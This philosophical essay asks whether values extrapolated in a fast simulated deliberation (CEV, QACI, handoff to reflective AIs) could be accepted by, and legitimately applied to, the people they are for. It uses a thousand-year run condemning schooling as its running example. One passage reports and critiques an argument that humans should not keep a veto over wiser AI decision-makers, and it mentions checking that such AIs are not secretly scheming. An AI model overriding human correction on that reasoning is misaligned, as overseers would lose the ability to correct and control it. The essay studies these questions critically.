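# Can Values Worked Out in a Fast Simulated Deliberation Be Accepted by the People They Are For?

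## What it means to extrapolate values in a short time

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would value under better conditions, such as more knowledge and more time to think. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) argued that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

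One way to find out what people would think after long reflection is to simulate the reflection. Engineers would build models of the people concerned, give the models better information, let them deliberate, and see what values they reach. A fast enough computer could fit centuries of deliberation into hours. The real people would see only the start and the end, and they might not recognise the final values as theirs. Could they accept such a result? If they did not, would anyone have the right to act on it for them?

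### Why anyone would look past present values

What people say they want depends partly on guesses about the world, which can be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not get him what he wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds other cases, some of them harder. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring that. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, believing he acts out of goodwill, might stop if he could see how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. Fred lacks a fact, the avenger lacks an argument, and the campaigner lacks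 knowledge of himself. It is much more natural to say that Fred wanted box B all along than that the avenger wanted peace all along, and the extrapolations that matter most are more like the avenger's case than Fred's.

The other reason is that moral views change. Yudkowsky points out that people alive today remember racial segregation on American buses, and that slavery once seemed normal and harmless. People today probably have some practice that their successors will judge the same way, and a powerful machine built to serve present values could make the mistake permanent. According to the Arbital entry, the ancient Greeks would have programmed such a machine to bring about glorious deaths in battle. *ProgressGym* (2024) pursues a data-driven approach, which infers the direction of moral progress from the historical record and extends it. The paper identifies a key difficulty with this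 approach, which is that the data can amplify moral concepts people already have, but it is unclear how new ones would emerge. It suggests moral reasoning by AI as a remedy. A person, or a model of a person, has to do the reasoning, and this takes time.

### A thousand years in a working day

Clock time is the time that passes for the actual people outside the simulation, while subjective time is the time that passes within it. In *Welfare and felt duration*, the philosopher Mogensen discusses the possibility that some persons in the near future will experience far more subjective time than we do in the same clock time, so that a pain lasting seconds for them might resemble one lasting hours for us. More deliberation would likewise fit into the same clock time. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a whole brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular brain, that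 runs ten thousand times faster than the biological original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the original's speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

A thousand years of 365.25 days contain 8,766,000 hours. A simulation running a million times faster than real time would cover them in about 8 hours and 46 minutes. Each hour of real time covers about 114 subjective years, and each minute nearly two.

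Suppose a population votes at 8:00 a.m. to run such a simulation for 1,000 subjective years and to act on the outcome. At 4:45 p.m. the operators announce that a practice the population cherishes is gravely wrong. Almost any practice would serve as an example, but sending children to school suits the case because hardly anyone now suspects it is wrong. Yudkowsky includes it among several things that a later age might regard as a crime. Parents who picked up their children at 3:00 p.m. would learn before dinner that they had been seriously harming them by sending them to school.

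The factor of a million is an assumption, since no emulation of a person exists at any speed. With a factor of ten thousand the same run would take about five weeks, and with a factor of a thousand it would take a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the consequences of AI that can replace human researchers, expects decades of intellectual development to be compressed into years or months, which is closer to a factor of ten or a hundred. Lower speeds reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. Speed alone is harmless, because a machine that did one subjective hour of thinking in a few milliseconds would be only an hour of thought ahead of the people who started it. The difficulty arises when a long deliberation takes little clock time, because the people who started it are still alive and have changed little by the time it finishes.

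### Who accepts the result, and when

The originals are the people whose values the process extrapolates and who must live with the result. The simulated participants are the modelled versions of them who deliberate. Suppose that the simulated participants do not age, so that each original has one counterpart throughout. At eight o'clock the two groups are equally attached to schools. Then somebody in the simulation raises a doubt. Others resist it, a few families try alternatives with mixed results, and by the subjective year 600 (about a quarter past one in the afternoon) most of the participants have changed their minds. By the end of the run, the originals have spent a day at work, and the simulated participants have become as sure that schooling is wrong as people today are that slavery is wrong.

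The simulated participants are not simply the originals a little later, so their agreement does not settle whether the originals can accept the result. A woman who changes her mind over forty years has memories that connect her old opinion to her new one. The originals have no such memories, and announcing the result does not give them any. Whether the simulated participants live through anything in the full sense depends on how the simulation works. Yudkowsky hoped to predict people's decisions without modelling them in so much detail that the models became people, but he worried that this restriction might bias the extrapolation or stop it from getting started. Saying that the simulated participants lived through the change means at least that the simulation contains the steps by which their opinions changed.

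For the originals, "accepting the result" can mean four different things.

| Kind of acceptance | What the originals do | When it could happen in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | Agree to the procedure before anyone knows its result | 8 a.m. |
| Acceptance on sight | Agree with the result when they first see it | 4:46 p.m. |
| Acceptance after explanation | Agree once someone has presented the reasons | That evening, or over the following weeks |
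| Acceptance after reflection | Agree after going through a comparable deliberation themselves | Not within a lifetime, at ordinary speed |

The population consented to the run in advance by voting for it, but such consent may be easy to get. The Arbital entry observes that people who disagree about an answer can more easily agree on a method for finding it while the answer is still unknown. At eight in the morning, the supporters of schooling and its few critics can both expect the result to vindicate them. By evening the result favors closing the schools, and the supporters can fairly say that they voted only for an inquiry.

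People would almost certainly not accept the extrapolated values on first seeing them. Yudkowsky imagines the Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he expects that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and that some would start to doubt abolition if it led there. He thinks any much better future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today. If that is right, their initial horror is only weak evidence against the result, though it isn't evidence for it either, since a botched simulation would also horrify them.

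Suppose the operators publish the reasons over the next few weeks and most parents come to accept the result. It has then failed on sight and passed after explanation. It could still fail after reflection, because a skillfully written summary might hide a weak step that the parents would find if they had a few decades to look for it. The reverse can also happen, and Yudkowsky's measure of "distance" allows for it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, together with how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person readily agrees once somebody explains. At medium distance, the wish becomes obvious only in retrospect, after extended education and argument, so such a result would fail after a few weeks of explanation and pass after reflection. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible, so explaining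 it doesn't help.

Acceptance after reflection is also the only one of the four that nobody can observe in the running case, because the originals don't have a thousand years to reflect. Instead, the operators can offer the simulated participants' agreement as a forecast of what the originals would come to think. The originals cannot check this forecast by waiting, and it is only as reliable as the simulation is accurate.

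### Acceptance, legitimacy and correctness

People may accept a wrong result or reject a right one. The Arbital entry notes that "not every change is an improvement" and describes a civilisation whose members, over a thousand years of altering their own brains, accidentally bliss themselves out. They would presumably accept that outcome. In another of the entry's examples, the Greeks peek at what their machine is about to do and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in it.

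Some philosophers would narrow this gap. On the theory of ethics that Arbital attaches to CEV, asking what is right is the same as asking what an idealised version of yourself would want if it knew all the facts, had considered all the arguments and understood itself completely. Correctness is then very close to acceptance after reflection, provided that the reflection is ideal, but it remains separate from the other three kinds of acceptance. A run on real hardware may also fall short of the ideal, so its participants could agree unanimously on something that their idealised versions would reject.

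Legitimacy is the standing that entitles someone to act on a result for people who may disagree with it. A voter on the losing side of an election can think the new government's policy foolish and still accept its right to carry the policy out. A stranger who breaks into a house to replace a dangerous boiler had no right to do so, even if the new boiler is good. Similarly, the announcement about schooling might be true even though nobody has the right to close the schools on Monday. Perceived legitimacy, which an opinion poll would measure, is whether the originals think the result has this standing, and they can be mistaken in either direction.

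Yudkowsky writes that CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to move his own opinions towards it. This leaves people free to disagree, which has some value. But the machine would still act on the extrapolated wishes, and if it shut the schools, parents may not take much comfort from being free to disapprove.

### What the short run takes away

The originals cannot follow the whole argument. Listening to even one simulated participant at ordinary speed would take a thousand years, so the originals can only hear a drastic summary, and whoever prepares it decides which steps in the argument to include.

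The people the values are for also lose the chance to object midway. *On the potential of superfast minds* says that to a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed, a dropped teacup takes hours to reach the carpet, and the running case is a hundred times faster than that. If a mother hears that the deliberation is turning against schools and spends ten minutes writing a protest, nineteen years pass for the participants before they receive it. They may have dealt with her point long before, or have moved so far past it that they no longer see why it mattered to her.

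The originals also can't try the new values out. Given more time, a family with doubts about schooling could keep a child at home for a year and see how it went, and the neighbours could watch. Institutions have no time to adjust either. Teachers would need other work, employers would need another way to judge applicants, and laws that depend on schools would need rewriting. It takes even longer for a new generation to grow up with the new arrangement and find it ordinary. That could happen more than thirty times in a thousand years, but it can't happen in a working day.

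The population could make up for part of this afterwards by spending ten years reading the record and running trials before it closed any schools. If the result is correct, though, children would be harmed for another ten years. Waiting also would not restore the chance to object midway. For that, the operators would have to pause the run at intervals and let the originals intervene. The long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, was first conceived as something real people would do at ordinary speed.

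People who disagree about whether such a run could be legitimate tend to disagree about which of these losses matter. Some think a sound process is enough, however fast it runs. Others think that people have to live through a change in their values for the new values to be their own, that the people affected have to take part themselves, or that reflection should happen slowly or in stages.

1. Can anyone explain the result to the originals fairly? The parents would have to grasp the reasons against schooling, and not merely take the machine's word for it or give in to very good persuasion.
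2. Does the simulation track real deliberation? If the originals did have a thousand years, they might keep their schools.
3. Do people accept conclusions that they had no part in reaching? They might refuse even when the explanation is fair and the simulation accurate, because nobody asked them along the way.

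## The view that a sound process is enough, however fast it runs

Some people would tell the parents in the running case that it doesn't matter whether the steps leading to a result took a day or a thousand years. On their view, the result deserves trust if the parents would count every step as an improvement in their thinking, such as learning a fact or noticing a bad argument. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, argues that humanity should avoid locking in its present morals and should pass the question of how to shape the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He adds that a short reflection is better than a long one if it suffices, and thinks it may take very little clock time if uploaded humans or AI systems with the right aims do much of the thinking.

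### Why speed might not matter

Two runs of the same simulation could have the same participants, who raise the same doubts in the same order and reach the same verdict on schools, even if one run takes 8 hours and 46 minutes and the other, at ordinary speed, takes a thousand years. Every reason that supports the slow run's verdict would also support the fast run's, because both runs contain the same reasons. Pausing the fast run for nine centuries before letting it finish would not make its verdict any wiser.

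People also trust this kind of change in themselves. A woman who learns more, hears better arguments and comes to understand her own motives may hold opinions at sixty that would have shocked her at twenty, and she will usually think the later opinions are better. Ideal adviser theories rely on a similar thought. They hold that a person's good depends on what a fully informed version of her would want for her.

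However, a person can approve of each step without approving of where the steps lead. Call the original person V0 and her simulated counterpart after *n* years V*n*. Suppose V0 would approve of V1's values once she heard the reasons, V1 would approve of V2's, and so on up to V1000. V0 might still disapprove of V1000's values, just as someone who can't tell neighbouring shades on a paint chart apart can tell white from grey. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each year's change has a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance that all thousand changes are sound is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require reducing the chance of a mistake each year to about one in 19,500.

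A defender of the fast run can reply that the slow run has these problems too, because they come from the length of the deliberation. That seems right, and later participants may also correct earlier mistakes, which would make the 37 percent estimate too pessimistic. But in the slow run V1000's verdict reaches people who have grown up a thousand years after V0, while in the fast run it reaches V0 herself the same day. The defender therefore needs an account of how far an extrapolation can go and still guide action on behalf of the person it started from, and Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains one.

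### What CEV counts as an improvement

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because it holds the diamond he wants. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside the boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred learns why B was the better choice if he looks inside, but if the helper moves the diamond, he gets what he wanted without learning anything.

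CEV extends the idea to all of humanity, and its definition is a string of short clauses that Yudkowsky calls poetic.

| Clause | What it asks for | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Correct factual mistakes | Fred learns where the diamond is |
| Thought faster | Allow more and better thinking | Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds, after another week, a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear |
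| Were more the people we wished we were | Give weight to the changes people want in themselves | Fred wants to kill Steve, but also wants to be free of hatred |
| Had grown up farther together | Include people's influence on each other | The person extrapolated has not made her decisions alone in a padded cell |
| Converges rather than diverges | Leave options open where the outcome is unpredictable | Choices that humanity has yet to make |
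| Cohere rather than interfere | Act where strong, clear wishes agree | A strong preference of 10 percent of people may offset a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Count only the desires a person would want counted | Ask Fred whether he wants a desire included before asking what he wants |
| Interpreted as we wish | Allow the process to rewrite or replace itself | Humanity might prefer something other than CEV |

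The case of Steve shows how the clauses work together. Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. His mental history shows that his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, and he classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that the extrapolation would look as simple as the case of the two boxes if people could routinely edit their own minds.

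The extrapolation is convincing because Fred already holds a standard by which the murder is wrong. The verdict on schools would be convincing in the same way if the parents already believed that nobody should harm a child for an adult's convenience, and the participants had discovered that schooling does this. It would be much less convincing if the participants had judged schools by a new standard they picked up in year 400.

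Some people may also not want their values improved. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries that status games make many people want to protect their moral views from further reflection. If the process includes only the changes these people would welcome, their views will hardly change, even in a thousand years. If it changes their views anyway, its defenders can no longer claim that each step was an improvement by the person's own standards.

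Yudkowsky illustrates extrapolation by imagining giving someone new knowledge, having her sit down and think for a year, and seeing what her opinion is after fifty years of growing up. The thousand-year run in the running case is twenty times as long as those fifty years.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Three quantities limit how much the AI can do with what it extrapolates. Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and no way to know more. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance, as before, is roughly how hard the wish would be to explain to the present person. If spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

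In a harder version of Fred's story, he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks him what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. He would need years of education before he could answer. By then he would have rejected many of his people's beliefs, and different possible Freds would write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But even now he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

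Yudkowsky thinks that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 percent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no one now can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Preventing a narrow range of futures takes less influence than steering everyone into one, so he asks for less agreement before the AI does it. Protecting cheesecakes also does less harm if the forecast is wrong, because people lose very little by keeping a few but lose years by reorganising their lives around them. If the forecast is right, there will still be cheesecakes when people learn to value them.

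Yudkowsky is stricter about what people may do for each other. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy interfering in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions, since granting Fred a fatal wish because he insisted would not help him either. The operators of the thousand-year run fall awkwardly between the two cases, because they have a machine's forecast but will look to a parent much like the politician.

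### When the result is horrifying

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, using the example of Americans in 1800, who would have been horrified by the America of 2000. If they had held a veto, they might well have used it, blocking abolition along with everything else that shocked them. Requiring the original people to like the result would block many of the improvements that extrapolation is supposed to find.

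The comparison supports the fast run less than it seems to, because people in 1800 never had to live under the laws of 2000. Their descendants did, after growing up with most of the changes already in place. The running case is more like announcing the laws of 2000 in Philadelphia in 1800 and enforcing them within days. Someone could think those laws were better and still doubt that anyone had the right to impose them that way.

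Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. One possible safeguard is a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts and returns a single bit, yes or no. The judge can't send back corrections, because that would mean choosing the future himself. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." For the same reason, he would let the programmers try perhaps three versions of the process before giving up. Picking one of three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the outcome. Picking one of sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

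The judge could easily reject a world of paperclips. Yudkowsky also imagines a harder case, in which an extrapolation has led infants away from becoming human. The judge sees weeping parents, reads wise-sounding justifications in moral philosophy, and must decide whether the grief is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some wrong. In the running case, a Last Judge at 4:45 p.m. would see empty classrooms, distraught parents and a very long argument. He would be no better able than the parents to tell a moral discovery from a subtle error, so the safeguard mainly protects against gross failures.

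In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks look at their machine's plans and are appalled. They could instead refuse to look, but then they might miss a flaw in the program that could turn their world into paperclips. Checking protects against such failures, but it also tempts the checkers to override any result they dislike, which defeats the purpose of extrapolating. Looking inside the process may also be dangerous, since a simulated future could contain material that manipulates whoever views it. Arbital suggests, among other precautions, putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if he answers 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no.

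Arbital also sketches a check without a living judge, for the case in which most of humanity turns out to be selfish at heart.

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and these get a yes-or-no vote on the first result, with no power to amend it.
3. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of the process that would act alone and ignore other people's welfare if it had the power.
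4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes get a vote on the new result. If that is also no, the AI shuts down safely.

This removes the temptation to meddle, because no living contributor sees the outcome and decides on it. But it does not add to the original people's acceptance of the outcome, because the voters are extrapolated too.

Yudkowsky lists reasons why he might still disagree with a CEV: he may have missed something, his own volition may differ from humanity's, he may just be ornery, or the extrapolation may be wrong. Since a CEV has no moral authority, he need not change his mind. But he thinks it silly, and even harmful, to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing arguments against a good answer. He also guesses that a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning, since they ought to invent their own philosophies. On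 this plan, the operators would not publish the reasons against schooling in the weeks after the run, so the parents would have no chance to accept the result after hearing it explained.

### Agreeing on the method first

People might still have reason to accept a result they dislike if they had good grounds to choose the procedure beforehand. Arbital's argument for this begins with two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI that assumed the other's number, and both would object to a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which neither believes. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability and prefers simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass.

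Similarly, Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict. Before anyone has computed those wishes, Alice can't give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn a good argument that the AI should follow hers rather than Bob's. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious choice for all of them to agree on. Arbital notes that it would also help if the AI never told them the result.

However, if the AI sides with Millikan, Nannikan can check the answer by measuring an electron in a laboratory, whereas the parents cannot repeat the thousand years. The method is also less neutral than it looks. A commenter on the entry imagines five people who disagree about whom to count and how much. Alice proposes equal weight for every living person; Bob includes every creature that can plausibly be extrapolated; Carol, who is rich, prefers weight by present influence; Dennis, who is old-fashioned, adds all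 the dead; and Evelyn, who has many children, adds future generations. None of these proposals stands out enough to end the argument. Another commenter, on Soares's essay, argues more broadly that people judge methods of extrapolation by their own preferences, so whichever method they pick will reflect some of their values. The commenter doesn't mind this, so long as nobody calls the method neutral.

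### Writing the thinking time into the goal

CEV leaves open how to turn its clauses into a program. It is one of a family of proposals that, according to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out what he believed was the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that an AI could pursue without caveats or restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The commenter who worried about frozen moral views likes Christiano's design because it assumes less about what moral claims ultimately are, so people who disagree about that might be able to accept the same procedure. "Not terrible" is also a much lower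 standard than legitimacy, since a world without schools could easily meet it and the parents could still reject that world.

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, builds the thinking time out of many short stretches of one person's life. Leake and Persson work out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. An example with a user called Cindy makes the procedure easier to follow.

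1. A program generates a gigabyte of random data and shows it to Cindy. This is the question.
2. Cindy works for a fixed interval and saves a file. This is the answer.
3. Cindy starts a powerful AI. Its goal is to maximise whatever utility function, meaning a rule for scoring outcomes, her file would have contained if the question had read "what should the utility function be?"
4. The random data works like a serial number. Because the same gigabyte is so unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance, the AI can use it to pick out Cindy and the interval from everything else in the world, and then work out what she would have done with a different question.
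5. The hypothetical Cindy doesn't have to solve the problem in one interval. She can write down her progress and return an expression that means "whatever I would answer if the question were these notes". Another hypothetical Cindy then starts from the same moment, reads the notes and continues.

If QACI(*q*) stands for the answer Cindy would have given to question *q*, the first Cindy can answer with QACI(*notes 1*), the next with QACI(*notes 2*), and so on to any depth, until one returns a utility function. The AI can start acting on its best guess at the result and keep improving that guess. Meanwhile, it has a reason to avoid damage, because almost any utility function Cindy might choose would penalize wrecking the world.

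*The QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts on the proposal, lists some of them under implementing the long reflection or CEV. QACI handles the passage of time differently from the running case. If each interval lasted a day, a thousand years would take a chain of 365,250 Cindys, but none of them would be more than a day older than the real one. The last would have almost everything in common with the first, and nobody in the chain would have lived for centuries among people who thought schools were wicked.

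The notes, however, could change a great deal. A gigabyte holds roughly a billion letters, or around 167 million words. Cindy would need about 460 days to read them at 250 words a minute without sleep. If she has one day, she can read at most a small fraction and must trust her predecessors about the rest. Much like the parents, she and every other Cindy far enough down the chain depend on a summary.

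Another worry is that, in some interval, a hypothetical Cindy might get hit by a truck, or drop a cup on the keyboard and return gibberish. The AI could put a slightly different version of each question to each of a thousand Cindys and ignore garbled replies. That would help less if a persuasive bad idea got into the notes and spread to all the Cindys.

QACI also starts from one person, while CEV starts from everyone. Soares guesses that extrapolating him alone would give nearly the same result as extrapolating humanity, perhaps because his extrapolated self would choose to run everyone's CEV. If the same is true of Cindy, the choice of person hardly matters. But her neighbours have no way to check that, and they may reasonably want more than her good intentions before a machine closes their schools based on her notes.

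### Handing decisions to AI that reflects

A recent version of the view relies on AI systems rather than simulated humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems that change their values in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. On this view, speed is an advantage because rapid technological change may require decisions sooner than any human can make them well.

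One of his conditions is that people have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences but remain willing to revise their values, and be far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions. They should have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company. The AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise look for a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up with one theory, 30 percent with another and 20 percent with a third, the AIs would decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions.

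Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that people would find the results alien. Over long periods, he argues, values either stay fixed or drift. Keeping them fixed would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If they drift, the distant future will look alien to us with or without AI, so strangeness is no special objection to handing over to AI. This argument is reasonable for the distant future, but it is much weaker when the change happens in an afternoon. The parents would not otherwise have had to live with the values of a thousand years from now, and they have no reason to adopt strange values now just because somebody's values will eventually be strange.

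His other argument is closer to Fred and the boxes. If you would refuse a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. In the same way, if you would pursue an aim after further reflection, you have a reason to pursue it now. The argument works if the forecast of your reflection is reliable. The drink example makes reliability look easy to achieve, because a chemist can test for poison.

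He also doubts that humans should keep a veto. Giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make Carlsen play worse, and he thinks a human veto over a wiser AI would do similar harm, especially since the AI's most valuable corrections would often be the ones people most resist. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would be in the amateur's position. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and anyone can look up Carlsen's record. To test an AI's philosophical ability, Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. Philosophers can judge arguments about questions they understand, but their approval would be much weaker evidence for a conclusion that took a thousand years to reach and that they, too, found bizarre.

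He offers people who remain unconvinced a bargain in which humans could keep control of the solar system while the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He also wants humans to be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process. Under the bargain, the parents would keep their schools. That may be sensible, but it avoids the question of whether the parents ought to accept the verdict, because the AIs would apply it elsewhere.

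### Volition all the way down

The case for a sound process depends on knowing that the process is sound. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". However much it idealises people, its answer is still correct only because humanity would want it, so designers have to solve the whole extrapolation problem before they can rely on the answer. Kazeev and Phan would rather have AI systems aim at competence, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People can test each of these against something other than approval, such as facts for accuracy and outcomes for competence.

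Applied to the running case, their proposal would catch some errors but not others. If the participants concluded that classrooms stunt children's growth, researchers could check by measuring children, but no measurement would settle whether adults have any business directing a child's day. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to adapt to people's differing views on questions like the second, so the schools would stay open for the families who wanted them. Their honesty limit also forbids lying to people for their own good, even when the lie would work, so operators who were certain of the verdict still could not invent a frightening statistic to persuade the parents.

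Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He argues that anyone who says humans are too rotten to extrapolate must be comparing them with an ideal that a human mind came up with. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of people that produced that ideal. He adds that if there is a moral argument any open-minded person would have to accept, the process should arrive at it. This is a fair defence of starting from what people want, but it does not provide what Kazeev and Phan were asking for, which was an outside check on whether a particular run has gone wrong.

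*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, which aims at human flourishing throughout the development and use of AI, but it does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Without an endpoint, defenders of a fast run could not claim that it brings people sooner to values they would have reached anyway. Even if every step were an improvement, the operators would have no particular reason to stop at year 1,000 rather than year 900 or year 3,000, when the participants might think differently about schools.

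### What a thousand-year run would license

Yudkowsky's measure of distance gives the operators some guidance on what to do with the verdict. A verdict that took many years to reach can still be a short distance away, because a proof can take centuries to find and an afternoon to check. Suppose that in the year 600 the participants discovered a plain fact about what classrooms do to children, along with evidence that any parent could examine. Most parents would agree once someone showed them the evidence, so the distance would be short, and acting on the verdict would be much like giving Fred box B. The operators would also have little need to act for the parents, since those who had seen the evidence would take their children out of school themselves.

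If the parents would need years of education before the verdict became obvious, the distance is medium. Yudkowsky does not rule out positive action here, but he wants much more predictability and agreement for it than for a warning. A chain of reasoning with a 37 percent chance of being sound throughout would fall far short of that standard. If the parents would find the verdict incomprehensible no matter how long anyone explained it, the operators would have grounds for little more than a warning.

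"Stop sending children to school" could be a warning or an instruction. It is phrased as a "don't", and Yudkowsky wants future selves to have a strong ability to tell us to stop when we are about to do something we will regret. But he also asks how much influence a change requires, and closing every school would push a whole population into a narrow range of futures that almost nobody has chosen. A more modest response, and the nearest equivalent of protecting the cheesecakes, could be for the operators to tell parents that they may come to regret schooling, keep home education legal, and oppose any law that would make compulsory attendance hard to repeal.

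The history of slavery complicates this, because abolition was also a "stop" that took enormous influence to bring about, and a rule that favoured caution could have delayed it. But in 1800 some people were much closer to accepting abolition than others. Enslaved people needed no extended education to see the case for it, and the abolitionists had already seen it. In the schooling case, a few critics and perhaps a good many children already object at eight in the morning. If the victims of a practice already object to it, the verdict against it is not alien to all of the originals, and the case for acting is stronger than everyone else's shock would suggest.

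The preference for warnings is also less secure than it looks. Within days of writing the rules about coherence and influence, Yudkowsky decided that they should not necessarily be part of the initial process, because he feared they would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first attempt. He thought a sufficiently strong agreement among extrapolated wishes might have to be able to rewrite the process entirely. Later in the paper he says he would not object to a rule that medium-distance wishes must cohere without conflicting with long-distance vetoes, so the preference for warnings might survive. But the extrapolated wishes could also vote to remove it. In the running case, the parents would be protected from an incomprehensible "do this" only as long as the simulated participants wanted them to be.

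Yudkowsky hoped that a CEV would be limited to emergency first aid for civilisation and would leave people to decide their own futures. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody understood, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. The parents could ask for the same. They might not need to follow the whole argument against schools, but they would need to understand why they should trust the process that produced it. If the CEV did not disclose its reasoning, the operators would have to explain this without its help.

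## The view that a person must live through a change of values to own it

Even if the operators give the parents good reasons to trust the process, a mother could accept them all and still say that the conclusion belongs to somebody else. The simulated woman has her name and childhood memories, but she came to hate schools over a thousand simulated years, while the mother spent a day at work. The mother can admire that woman's reasoning and feel no more bound by her wishes than by a wise stranger's.

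The objection has little force if the participants have discovered a fact. If classrooms stunt children's growth, it doesn't matter who noticed. But on some theories of what is good for people, as the philosopher Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the right sort of desire makes claims about a person's good true and doesn't merely track their truth. A stranger can track the truth about this mother's good as well as she can, perhaps better, but if desires make it true, they need to be her own.

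### The better-informed adviser

Ideal adviser theories try to correct a person's mistakes while keeping her desires her own. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want herself to want or pursue if she looked at her present situation with full, vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser wants things for the actual person because the adviser's own desires may not suit her. A fully informed person might long to work on a difficult problem in mathematics, but that has little to do with what would make life good for her uninformed self.

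The operators in the running case need the same distinction. The verdict they announce at 4:45 p.m. is the participants' own opinion, but Railton's test concerns what each participant would want for her original, who has a job and a seven-year-old who likes his teacher. The participant might want the schools closed that night. She might also want her original to let the boy finish the school year and to start reading some of the arguments herself.

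Railton also held that what is valuable for someone must connect with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational or aware. Anything else, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*). *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories to a similar intuition, that the ends we use to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Railton's qualification matters here because the participants, who are more rational and aware than the mother, find life without schools very attractive. But if it takes a thousand years to become that aware, she may find the result just as alien after hearing that her counterpart likes it.

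An adviser who compares possible lives must also know what it would be like to live each one. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view". For a woman choosing between a religious life and various secular ones, it would include her outlook as the person she would be after each choice. It is hard to see how anyone could reach this point of view. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, and his best-known objection concerns an adviser who surveys many lives in sequence.

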